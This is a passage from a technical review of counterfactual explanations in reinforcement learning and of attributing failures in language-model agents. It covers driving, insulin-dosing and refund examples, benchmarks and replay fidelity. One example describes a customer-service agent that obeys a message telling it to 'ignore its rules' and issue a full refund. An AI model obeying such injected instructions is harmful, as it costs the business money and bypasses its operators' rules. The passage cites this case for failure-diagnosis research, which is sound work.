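Their stated problem is to find the closest sequence that earns a higher return than the recorded one. They turn this into maximising $G - \lambda D$, where $G$ is the return and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the record. Since they don't assume that anyone knows the transition probabilities, they search for a policy $\mu$ that generates good sequences. Strictly, the problem calls for the policy whose single best possible run scores highest. No existing method optimises that, so they optimise the average:

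$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,G(\tau'(\mu)) - \lambda D\,\bigr]$$

where $\tau'(\mu)$ is a run of the policy from the recorded starting state. They argue that a policy with a high average will probably also have a high best run. The gamble is a counterexample. If we ignore the distance term, a search for the best single run chooses the gamble, while a search for the best average chooses the safe action. For advice, the average is the right objective, so the substitution makes the method more useful even though it no longer solves the stated problem.

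Training uses TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtracts the distance penalty at the end of each run. Every run has new chance events, so the result doesn't show what would have happened in the recorded episode. One policy also applies to a whole set of recorded episodes, such as a patient's history.

In one example, an agent sets the insulin dose of a patient with type 1 diabetes every three minutes and earns rewards for keeping blood glucose in a target range. One recorded hour had a return of 12.8. The best of three alternative dose sequences raised the return to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13 from the recorded doses, an average change of about 6% per dose. It also followed a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 milligrams per decilitre. The method can enforce such rules by using a fixed policy in the states they cover, so the advice stays within a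 doctor's prescription.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, using 12 recorded 20-step segments. They ran the new policy ten times from the start of each segment and counted a success if at least one run beat the recorded return. The success rate was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a baseline that ran the original policy again. When they trained and tested under three strengths of gravity, the success rate was 0.82 for the new policy and 0.50 for the baseline.

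The baseline policy had learned nothing new, so its 0.61 shows how easily luck can count as improvement. If the recorded run and the ten new runs were independent draws from the same distribution, the best of the 11 would be a new run with probability 10/11, so an unchanged policy would succeed 91% of the time. The actual runs must have varied less than that, or the recorded ones were unusually good. By the same measure, a policy that always gambles would beat a recorded return of 1 at least once in ten tries with probability $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, while the safe policy would never beat it. Comparing average returns over the ten runs would have been a better test of advice.

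A second measure accounts for how much the actions changed. It compares the best run of the new policy with the best run of the baseline, and counts the new policy as better if its extra gain outweighs its extra distance from the recorded episode. By this measure, the new policy was better in only 38% of the Lunar Lander cases with normal gravity, but in 94% of those with varied gravity, so the method may be most useful when the original policy has to cope with several environments.

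### The smallest change to a strategy

Kobialka and colleagues look for the smallest change to a strategy that makes it meet a target probability. They work with probabilities from the start, which avoids the problem of lucky runs.

Their example is an impatient loan applicant. The applicant fills in the form without advice and makes a mistake 5% of the time, after which they always end up without a loan. The bank approves half of the correct applications at once and sends the other half back for changes. The applicant then gives up with probability 0.7, and if they resubmit, the bank still refuses 20% of the time. The probability of ending without a loan is therefore

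$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2) = 0.411$$

The smallest change that brings this below 0.2 is to give up with probability 0.14 instead of 0.7 when the bank asks for changes, which lowers it to 0.198. The applicant can keep their other habits, including filling in the form without advice.

This advice meets both conditions from the gamble example. It depends only on the stage the application has reached, and it averages over everything the bank might do. But telling someone to give up with probability 0.14 is odd, since an applicant who wants the loan should always resubmit. The 0.14 comes from asking for the smallest change that meets the target. Such advice makes more sense for a trained agent that chooses actions at random, or for a bank that wants to know how many customers it has to persuade.

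The method measures change in three ways: the number of states where the strategy differs, the average difference over all states, and the largest difference in any state. Here, the applicant's strategy changes in one of the four states where they have a choice, and the difference there is 0.56. Minimising a combination of these measures favours advice that is short and not too drastic.

Kobialka and colleagues tested the method on models learned from real records, including loan applications and music-streaming sessions, with randomly generated starting strategies. The solver took about a second on average for the loan problems. On the larger streaming models, which have thousands of states, it often ran out of time unless the target was easy or clearly impossible to meet. They have not yet tested whether people can follow the advice, and they assume the bank does not change its behaviour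 when its customers do.

### Policies that are neural networks

A neural network has no table of states to edit. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, present a method called COUNTERPOL that changes the network's weights instead. The user names a target return $R_{\text{target}}$, and the method looks for a policy that minimises

$$|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

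$J_\pi$ is the new policy's average return. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the original policy $\pi_0$. The method repeatedly runs the current policy for a few episodes, estimates both terms and adjusts the weights slightly.

COUNTERPOL reaches its targets accurately. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a policy with an average return of 236 reached 451 when the target was 450, and 49 when the target was 50. In Lunar Lander, a policy with a return of about 50 tended to start slowly, drop quickly after the halfway point and land near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the lander descended evenly and landed a little further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it went into free fall and landed outside the flags. Someone has to watch the runs to notice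 these differences, because the method's output is another neural network.

The new policy may also not be the closest one that reaches the target. A strong penalty for departing from $\pi_0$ can keep the search from reaching the target, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace $\pi_0$ in the formula with the current policy after every few updates. This keeps each stage close to the previous one, but nothing limits how far the final policy is from the original. They prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to trust-region training, a common way of training agents in small steps, so the explanation it produces is just a better-trained agent.

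A target return is also a poor substitute for a target failure rate. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained in a version of the Highway simulator. After about 4 million steps, the agent learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for crashing. Setting a higher target return in COUNTERPOL could have the same effect.

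Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in COUNTERPOL's formula with a measure of one behaviour. For collisions, they picked six traffic situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the policy's probabilities of taking those actions. An explanation might then be that lowering this measure from 0.7 to 0.1 requires the agent to slow down instead of speeding up when a vehicle is close ahead, with almost no change in other situations. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented this adaptation, so the figures are only illustrative.

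A program can calculate this measure without running any episodes. But the measure uses only action probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the car still crashes. A search for the smallest change might correct the agent's actions in the six chosen situations and leave the agent just as dangerous in similar ones. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the situations can be very difficult. A developer who used this method would still have to count crashes in new traffic afterwards.

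### Advice that suits the agent

The people or agents who receive advice may differ in what they are willing or able to do. Hong and Wang (2024), in *Personalized Path Recourse*, train a policy to find a path that reaches a goal, resembles the original path and consists of actions the agent would be likely to take. Its reward for a path $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{goal}} + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{d + 1} + \lambda_2 \sum_t h(p_t)$$

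where $d$ is the edit distance from the original path, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. This lets the method compare paths of different lengths. $p_t$ is the probability that the agent would choose the action at step $t$, and $h$ turns that probability into a reward. It is zero for an action exactly as likely as a random choice, positive for likelier ones and negative for unlikelier ones. With five actions, a probability of 0.6 earns 1.1, while a probability of 0.02 costs 2.3.

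In one test, a taxi driver has taken a bad route that misses some money along the way or makes a detour. The method recommends a faster route over the highway to an experienced driver, and one on local roads to a beginner who avoids highways. In another test, the video-game character Mario runs straight into an enemy. The method recommends a path on which Mario jumps over the enemy and collects two coins if the player likes coins, and a path on which he collects none if the player avoids them. The two-coin path was closer to the policy of the player who likes coins (a divergence of 0.32) than to that of the player who avoids them (1.05).

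This makes sense when the advice is for a person with settled preferences. But when a trained agent has failed, its habits may be the cause, and this formula, like RACCER's fidelity measure, penalises departures from them. Hong and Wang don't test this conflict in their experiments. Instead of taking failed paths from the agents' own policies, they generated the taxi routes at random and made Mario always run to the right.

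The training procedure could also reward luck. In each round, it samples many paths and learns only from those with the highest rewards. If it tried the gamble 100 times, about five tries would win, and it would learn from those. This does no harm where the same actions always have the same results, but in traffic the method would first need to average the rewards over several runs of each path.

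### When no action would have helped

Some failures have no recourse in this sense, because no available sequence of actions succeeds. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* looks instead for the smallest change to the task that would make success possible.

In its example, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at the depot, but the driver starts at the coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot. No plan can work, so searching over actions cannot help. If the driver started at the depot, a six-step plan would succeed: load the meat, load the coffee, drive to the butcher, unload the meat, drive to the coffee shop and unload the coffee. The driver's starting location therefore explains the failure.

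The paper distinguishes two kinds of changed task. In an existential scenario, at least one plan meets the user's requirement, while in a universal scenario, plans exist and all of them meet it. Suppose the user wants the truck back at the depot after the deliveries. The driver could already return it, but might not. Adding the truck's return to the goal means that every successful plan includes it. For a trained agent, an existential scenario offers little reassurance, because the agent's policy may never take the safe sequence of actions.

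Someone still has to decide which parts of the task may change. A road authority could lower a speed limit, a manufacturer could add a sensor that detects motorcycles, and an operator could keep the car off the road in fog. The number of changes is a poor measure of how hard they are to make. The paper proves that finding such scenarios often has no higher computational complexity than finding a plan, but its proofs cover tasks where the outcome of every action is certain. A version for traffic, where outcomes are uncertain, would have to look for changes that make success likely enough.

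### Does retraining on corrections reduce later failures?

The most direct test of advice is to train an agent on it and count the failures in new episodes. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated driving policy that had learned by self-play, in which one policy controls many interacting cars. After 100 billion training steps, the policy still failed about 32% of difficult traffic tasks. Most of these failures were timeouts, where the car waited too long for a gap and didn't reach its goal in time.

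After a failure, the method returns to an earlier moment and tries again in each of five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy can already drive in all five because its training varied the rewards for things like safety and speed. The method chooses the moment using the policy's own estimates of how well the drive was going. It takes the highest estimate from roughly the last six seconds and the estimate at the failure, then returns to the latest moment when the estimate was at or above the midpoint of the two.

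A retry counts only if the car completes its task and the change of style doesn't cause any other vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner. The search found such a retry for 41% of the failures it covered. The method then runs the successful style again from the same moment with new random numbers, and 88% of these reruns pass. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the successful retries while driving in its normal style.

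This procedure addresses both parts of the hindsight problem. The car in a retry reacts only to what it can observe, so its actions don't depend on knowing the future. The method does use hindsight when it picks the best of five styles after seeing the results, so a second run checks whether the winning style was just lucky. This check is fairly weak, since a style that works half the time would still pass half the time. Without the second run, the at-fault collision rate was 3.1% instead of 2.57%, although the overall score hardly changed.

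Wei and colleagues tested the retrained policy on 1,000 difficult tasks not used for training, each with eight kinds of traffic. The score in the table runs from 0 to 100, and a task scores 0 if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. All the retrained policies had the same budget of 1 billion extra steps.

| Policy | Score | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 58.5 | 3.75% |
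| More ordinary training | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| Imitating the aggressive style everywhere | 65.4 | 4.46% |
| Imitating successful retries | 66.6 | 2.57% |

The retrained policy completed 45.9% of the tasks on which the original had timed out, compared with 4.9% after additional ordinary training. It still completed 95.1% of the tasks the original had completed, slightly less than the 96.3% after ordinary training, but its overall completion rate rose from about 68% to 79%. This is good evidence that training on counterfactual corrections can reduce later failures.

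The evidence is weaker for crashes than for timeouts. Additional ordinary training lowered the rate of at-fault collisions more than the corrections did. Imitating the aggressive style everywhere, without searching for corrections, achieved most of the improvement in score, so much of the benefit came from making a hesitant driving policy more assertive. The search helped mainly by teaching it when to be assertive, which avoided the extra collisions caused by imitating the aggressive style everywhere.

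The method also did better when it went back more than one second, scoring 65.2 when it always went back three seconds and 64.6 for five, compared with 62.8 for one. Restarting ordinary training from 0.8 seconds before each failure gave no improvement on the difficult tasks. These results are consistent with ACTER's motorway results, where earlier changes prevented more crashes.

Other recent systems are also selective about which corrections they learn from. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) identifies the states before a driving failure from which the car could still recover, and trains only on corrections for those states. *RefineDrive* (2026) takes candidate corrections from recorded human driving, tests each one in the scene where the failure happened, and assigns no correction if none works. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot learns only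 from the part of an episode in which a repair succeeded, because training on the whole episode would also teach it the mistakes that made the repair necessary.

Wei and colleagues worked with one original policy and five hand-picked driving styles, so their method can't correct a failure that needs a different style. They checked the effects on other vehicles when selecting retries, but did not measure them for the retrained policy. A car that no longer waits too long at junctions may complete more journeys partly by making other drivers wait.

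## Counterfactual replay of failures in language-model agents

Wei and colleagues could return to the moment before a driving failure because the drive took place in a simulator. Developers can often do the same with agents built on language models, since these agents act mostly within software. The language model writes the agent's next action, such as a database search or an email. A program carries out the action and adds the result to a transcript, which the model receives as input for its next action. Developers train many of these agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the terms used so far also apply to them. The state is the transcript together with the files, accounts and databases that the agent can change. The policy is the language model, which usually picks its words partly at random, so the same state can lead to different actions.

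Language-model agents may take dozens of steps, and a failure often shows later than the step that caused it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made its mistake in the second step, when it decided to refund the order, but the money leaves in the third.

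### The decisive step

Most research on locating such mistakes uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results when someone replaces a mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one. For a failed run, the decisive step is

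$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

This is the earliest step whose correction alone turns failure into success.

Suppose a customer is owed 15% of an £80 order, or £12, because it arrived late. An agent handles the complaint in four steps:

1. It looks up the order and confirms that it was late.
2. It searches for the compensation policy and opens last year's version, which gives 10%.
3. It refunds £8. The system allows only one refund per order.
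4. It emails the customer to confirm the £8.

The failure becomes visible at step 4, when the customer reads the email, but no change to the email would correct the refund. Either refunding £12 at step 3 or opening the current policy at step 2 would have prevented the failure. Step 2 is therefore decisive, because it is the earlier of the two.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every action after the corrected one is also correct. A real agent might open the right policy and then miscalculate the refund, but step 2 would still count as decisive. The assumption also means that blame is never divided between two mistakes, because correcting the first is assumed to remove the second. Read literally, it even makes a harmless mistake decisive. If the agent had mistyped the order number at step 1 and then corrected it, replacing the typo and making every later action correct would also produce a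 success.

People who label failed runs avoid this problem by judging which mistakes mattered. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 7.6 mistakes per run in 50 failed runs. Of the mistakes that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% had no effect on anything that followed.

### Reading the transcript

The easiest way to find the decisive step is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step it was. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 184 failed runs. Three experts had spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The models read the whole transcript at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

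Later methods do better on the same runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the point where the failure appears and picks up to four candidate steps. It then asks a model, for each step, whether repairing it would have prevented the failure. The paper compares this method with earlier ones, including CHIEF, which turns the transcript into a graph of causes, and AgenTracer, which trains a model for the task. The table gives the percentage of runs for which each method identified the exact step.

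| Method | 58 runs of a hand-built team | 126 runs of automatically built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole transcript at once | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| AgenTracer | 20.7 | 37.3 |
| CHIEF | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8 | 50.0 |

Runs by the automatically built teams are much easier, partly because they average about nine steps, compared with 52 for the hand-built team. Reading the whole transcript at once did no better than guessing on these runs. Some of the figures also come from the original papers rather than a common test. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested AgenTracer with four underlying models on some of the automatically built teams' runs. AgenTracer found the right step in only 2 to 12% of cases.

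Newer models alone have not solved the problem. Qi and colleagues gave 869 failed runs from several benchmarks to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models found the exact step that caused the failure in 20 to 31% of cases. On programming tasks of about 120 steps, they found it in 7 to 17%. Qi and colleagues' own method first lists the mistakes, then discards those that the agent corrected or that did not affect the outcome. It found the exact step in 34% of cases on average and in 24% on the long programming tasks.

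Unclear labels explain only part of these low scores. On customer-service tasks, Qi and colleagues' three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the decisive step, but the best method missed it in 47% of cases. Xia and colleagues suggest one reason. Their judges often blamed agents that retrieve or check information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. These agents also make many of the real mistakes, so blaming them is often correct.

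A model could also score well on some benchmarks without understanding the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif of several other benchmarks, on which always naming the last step would be correct 67 to 96% of the time.

A diagnosis can also help when it names the wrong step. Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice and had the agent retry its failed tasks. The average success rate rose from 78% to 89% with their method, and to 87% with a simpler one that asks a model for the critical step and some feedback. Only failed tasks got a second attempt, so the rate could not fall, and they did not report how many would have succeeded on a second attempt without advice. In a better test, they collected advice from a third of the tasks and gave it to the agent for the rest. Success rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or about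 ten tasks out of 176 based on the reported percentages.

### Redrawing a step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay tests a step by rerunning the agent. It treats the run as a structural causal model, in which the language model is the mechanism that produces each action. It keeps the recorded actions before step $k$, has the same model choose again at step $k$, and lets the agent continue from there. After many reruns, it compares the rate of bad outcomes with the recorded failure. Developers can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the transcript or switch to another model.

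In the refund example, suppose the agent opens the old policy 60% of the time. In 10% of those cases, it notices the date and finds the current policy before paying. With the current policy, it always pays £12.

| Step chosen again | Probability of the right refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.46 |
| 2. Open a policy | 0.46 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 0.10 |
| 4. Send the email | 0 |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, even though the agent always looks up the order correctly, because restarting from step 1 also gives the agent another chance at step 2. The success rate is then $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. To avoid blaming step 1, Shah selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point at which deciding again could still make the run succeed. Who&When instead selects the earliest point at which a correction would be enough.

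A drawback of Shah's rule is that the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. With 20 reruns, choosing again at step 3 would produce about two successes, too few to rule out an effect of zero, so the rule selects step 2. But with 200 reruns there would be about 20 successes, and the rule would select step 3. Redrawing also reveals little about mistakes that the agent makes consistently. If the agent opened the old policy 999 times out of 1,000, choosing again at step 2 would almost never help, and the developer would have to force the right action to discover that the step was decisive.

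When a failure requires two mistakes, Causal Agent Replay divides the responsibility with Shapley values, as with the two cars at the snowy junction. Shah tested this on an artificial example in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. Judging by the reported numbers, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing both steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so its effect is 0.91, while redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.7. These add up to 1.61, more than the total effect. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 each.

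Such artificial examples are the only evidence for the method's accuracy. They show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but Shah doesn't measure how well the method finds causes in real agents' failures.

### Finding the smallest repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for a correction as well as a cause. For each step $s_i$ of a failed run, a language model proposes three small edits, $s_i'^{(1)}$ to $s_i'^{(3)}$. The method replaces the step with each edit in turn, recomputes what follows and checks the result. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one edit leads to success and 0 otherwise:

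$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{the run succeeds with } s_i'^{(k)} \text{ in place of } s_i\bigr]$$

Among the edits that work, the method returns the one closest to the original. It measures closeness by counting the words or word fragments that match position by position, with a penalty for a difference in length. Inserting one word at the beginning shifts everything after it, so a tiny edit can score as a complete rewrite. When several edits worked, a measure that accounted for insertions and deletions would have selected the same one in 96% of cases on arithmetic problems, but in only 58% on two web-search benchmarks.

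CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. However, Bonagiri and colleagues executed the repairs only for the programming benchmark, where tests show whether a program works. For arithmetic and web search, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would have succeeded. In a manual check of 60 web-search repairs, nine were too unclear to score. The model's predictions were right for 91% of the rest on one benchmark and 86% on the other.

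| Benchmark | Failures repaired | How they checked the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 173 of 330 | Predicted by a model |
| Programming | 201 of 488 | Executed |
| General web search | 32 of 146 | Predicted by a model |
| Medical web search | 149 of 335 | Predicted by a model |

On the programming tasks, asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer repaired 80% of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate, though with larger edits. CausalFlow's rate is uncertain because the paper's counts of passes and failures on this benchmark add up to more than the number of problems. On arithmetic, the repairs raised accuracy from 75% to 88%, but a model that simply answered the questions also scored 88%. CausalFlow requires agents to record their reasoning in a fixed format, which had lowered their accuracy before any repairs.

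Counting a step as responsible when any of three edits works also makes false positives more likely. If a useless edit has a 10% chance of passing, because of luck or an error by the judge, at least one of three useless edits will pass 27% of the time.

DoVer, a method for teams of agents, tests fewer steps. As Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, DoVer uses the log to form a hypothesis about what went wrong, then changes a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. It accepts a change that succeeds in at least two of three replays, according to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026). This is stricter than requiring one success, but it doesn't rule out luck. If an agent recovers by itself 30% of the time, DoVer would accept an ineffective change with probability $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22$.

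AgenTracer, published in 2025, uses replay to train a model that diagnoses failures from transcripts. It replaces actions in failed runs with known correct ones to find which replacement rescues the run, and it also inserts errors into runs. The results become training labels, and the trained model can diagnose new failures without replaying them. Xia and colleagues object that changing one step of a team's run often changes later messages and tool results, so different replays may point to different steps. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, avoids some of this variation by repeating a successful run exactly up to the point where it inserts one error. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, although inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

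### Would the agent have recovered anyway?

Canale and Soulis subtract the agent's own chance of recovery. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents had to pay compensation, handle product recalls and correct stock records. For each run, 13 language models saw the full transcript, knew that the run had failed, and chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. As a placebo, it also continued five times after repeating its original action. If $a'$ is the replacement for action $a_t$ and $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds, the score is

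$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

The placebo matters because restarting the agent at a random step, with nothing changed, led to success 28% of the time. After subtracting such recoveries, the best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the worst by 32. No two models differed statistically after correcting for multiple comparisons. When one model had to change the last step, its score fell from 45 to 28, so always choosing the end of the run is a poor strategy here.

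One 44-step run failed because an email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with a placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none with a placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three with a placebo. If the repair at step 34 is good enough, the decisive step under the definition in Who&When is step 34 or an earlier one. A benchmark with that label would mark the nine models wrong, although their repairs worked more often.

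Choosing the expected step and repairing the run are different skills. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models about where the mistake was in 87% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

### Does the replay reproduce the original run?

All these reruns rely on the program being able to return to its state before the changed step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed rule that takes the correct next action and tries again when a tool fails, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states partway through runs and compared how the original (live) run continued from each state with how restored copies continued.

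In the main test, each copy was byte-for-byte identical to the saved state and started with the same random seed as the live run. The five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved state didn't record how far the live run had got through the seed's sequence of random numbers. Each copy started the sequence from the beginning, so all five drew the same numbers, which were different from the ones in the live run. Saving and restoring the position in the sequence removed every difference, as did rebuilding the state by repeating all the recorded actions from the start.

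A developer who compared the copies only with one another would have found nothing wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separately executed reference run. They found no earlier replay method for language-model agents that reported one.

The experiment used a fixed rule instead of a language model, so the consequences for real agents are still unknown. The final grades were the same in every condition because the rule retried each tool until it worked. A language model might give up or change its plan after a failed call, and small differences could then affect the outcome.

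Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined 71 real failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference was in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When they ignored printed text, 66 runs matched with the recorded settings and 70 with the resets.

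Even a replay that passes all these checks may respond differently to a new action, and counterfactuals always add one. Liu and Lu had two reconstructions of one failure that both passed. They added the same short program to each. It logged out with the current login token, then used an earlier token for one request to read data and one to write it. Both requests worked in the first reconstruction, where the random numbers had produced 20 different tokens. The system refused both in the second, where the current and earlier tokens were identical and logging out had therefore cancelled both.

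Canale and Soulis avoid much of this trouble by using a shop with no randomness. Before each change, they also repeat every recorded action and check that the results are identical.

### When a repair is recourse

Recourse is strongest where a developer can run the repaired step and a program can check the result. For example, if an agent writes a faulty program, the developer can change one step and run the tests to see whether they pass. The repair is also something the agent could have done, such as calling one of its tools with different inputs.

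Many companies run their agents on models hosted by someone else, and these may not give the same answer twice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and it reproduced none of the four answers they could compare. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. The hosted sample is tiny, but other researchers have also found that hosted models vary even when set to avoid randomness. Without exact repetition, a developer can't establish whether a repair would have prevented the failure in a particular run. They can still estimate how often the repair works, as Shah and as Canale and Soulis do. This estimate corresponds to ACTER's robustness score, while ACTER's validity test requires the same random outcomes as the original run.

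Irreversible actions also limit recourse. A replay may show that the agent should have refunded £12 instead of £8, but the £8 has already been paid and the customer has read the email, so the repair can only guide future cases. Replaying with live tools would also send a second email or make a second payment, and Shah leaves tools with such side effects out of scope. Developers therefore need a copy of the systems involved, and the reliability of the result depends on how closely the copy matches them.

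A repair can also use knowledge the agent did not have. CausalFlow gives the correct answer to the model that writes the repairs, but tells it not to use the answer directly. Without the answer, the share of proposed edits that worked fell by 21 percentage points on the general web-search benchmark and by 6 on the medical one, so some of those repairs depended on knowing the answer. On programming tasks the share rose by 6 points, which suggests that the repairs there did not need it.

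In the refund example, telling the agent to pay £12 at step 3 would fix the run, but the agent had not yet read the policy that gives this figure. Telling it to open the current policy at step 2 requires only that the search results show the date. Canale and Soulis's results suggest that the second kind of advice is only slightly less effective. Replacement actions that made the agent read something it had skipped raised its success rate by 41 points on average, compared with 47 for those that redid the faulty action directly. The two kinds of repair were used on different failures, so the comparison is rough.

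The most reusable advice came from the 33 failures where some of the information was in images. In 17 of them, the agent had never opened an attachment. Repairs for these 17 runs raised the success rate by 50 points on average, compared with 28 points for runs where the agent had looked at the images. Two models that could not process images still did well on these tasks, because telling the agent to open an attachment doesn't require knowing what is in it.

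## Whether people can use the explanations

A developer can test a repair for a language-model agent by running the agent again, but testing whether an explanation helps a person requires an experiment with people, which researchers seldom run. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users. When Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER, they knew of no earlier study of how people respond to explanations based on changing past actions.

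### Sixty people and nine crashes

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online and split them into two groups. Everyone saw ten motorway crashes with explanations. One group learned which action the car should have changed and what it should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. ACTER produced the explanations for both groups, but the researchers left out the alternative action for the second. Participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to name the action to change and a better one. The results cover nine of these crashes, because a display error spoiled a tenth.

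| | Saw the alternative action | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people per group, these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct identifications out of 270, and 46 and 50 successful corrections. Seeing the alternatives made no measurable difference. If we treat the answers as independent, the data are consistent with anything from an 8-point disadvantage to a 5-point advantage in correcting crashes. The real range is wider because answers from the same person tend to be alike, but a large benefit is unlikely.

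People who had seen the alternatives still rated their explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and said they felt more confident that they understood the agent. Ratings of satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The significant differences are weak evidence because Gajcin and Dusparic made eight comparisons, and none of the results would pass a strict correction for that many. The correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the lowest was 0.0085. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations were equally good.

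Gajcin and Dusparic worry that the extra confidence could lead people to rely on an agent they don't understand. Becoming surer without becoming more accurate is known as false confidence. But the researchers asked participants about their understanding in general, not how sure they were of each answer. Someone could rightly feel better informed about the ten explained crashes and still know they were guessing about the other nine.

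The experiment tested whether lay people can learn a general skill from ten examples. Nobody had to apply an explanation to the crash it explained, so the results do not show whether people can follow advice about that crash. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it's possible that both kinds of explanation helped, or that neither did.

Gajcin and Dusparic also chose unusual crashes for the test. Only one alternative sequence would have prevented each crash, whereas ACTER found more than two for the average crash. This made the answers easy to mark, but it left out the choice between several remedies that ACTER is meant to offer. The correct answer also depended on chance events in a single episode. A participant who had learned to brake early, which may be a good rule in most traffic, would get no credit if only a lane change would have prevented that crash.

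Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex for non-experts, who had to connect several states and actions with an outcome seconds later. They hope to find out whether experts can use the explanations for debugging.

### Finding out what is wrong with an agent

Earlier studies of counterfactual states had more encouraging results, but they used different tasks. Olson and colleagues asked 60 non-experts in machine learning to say which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and guessed. They then looked at 20 game screens with explanations, noted which objects each agent seemed to respond to, saw a chart of their own notes and guessed again.

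Thirty of the 60 participants saw the generated counterfactual states. Of these 30, 17 picked the flawed agent before seeing the images and 27 did afterwards. None could say from the videos what the flaw was, but 60% could after seeing the images, which showed that the agent could not see its own ship.

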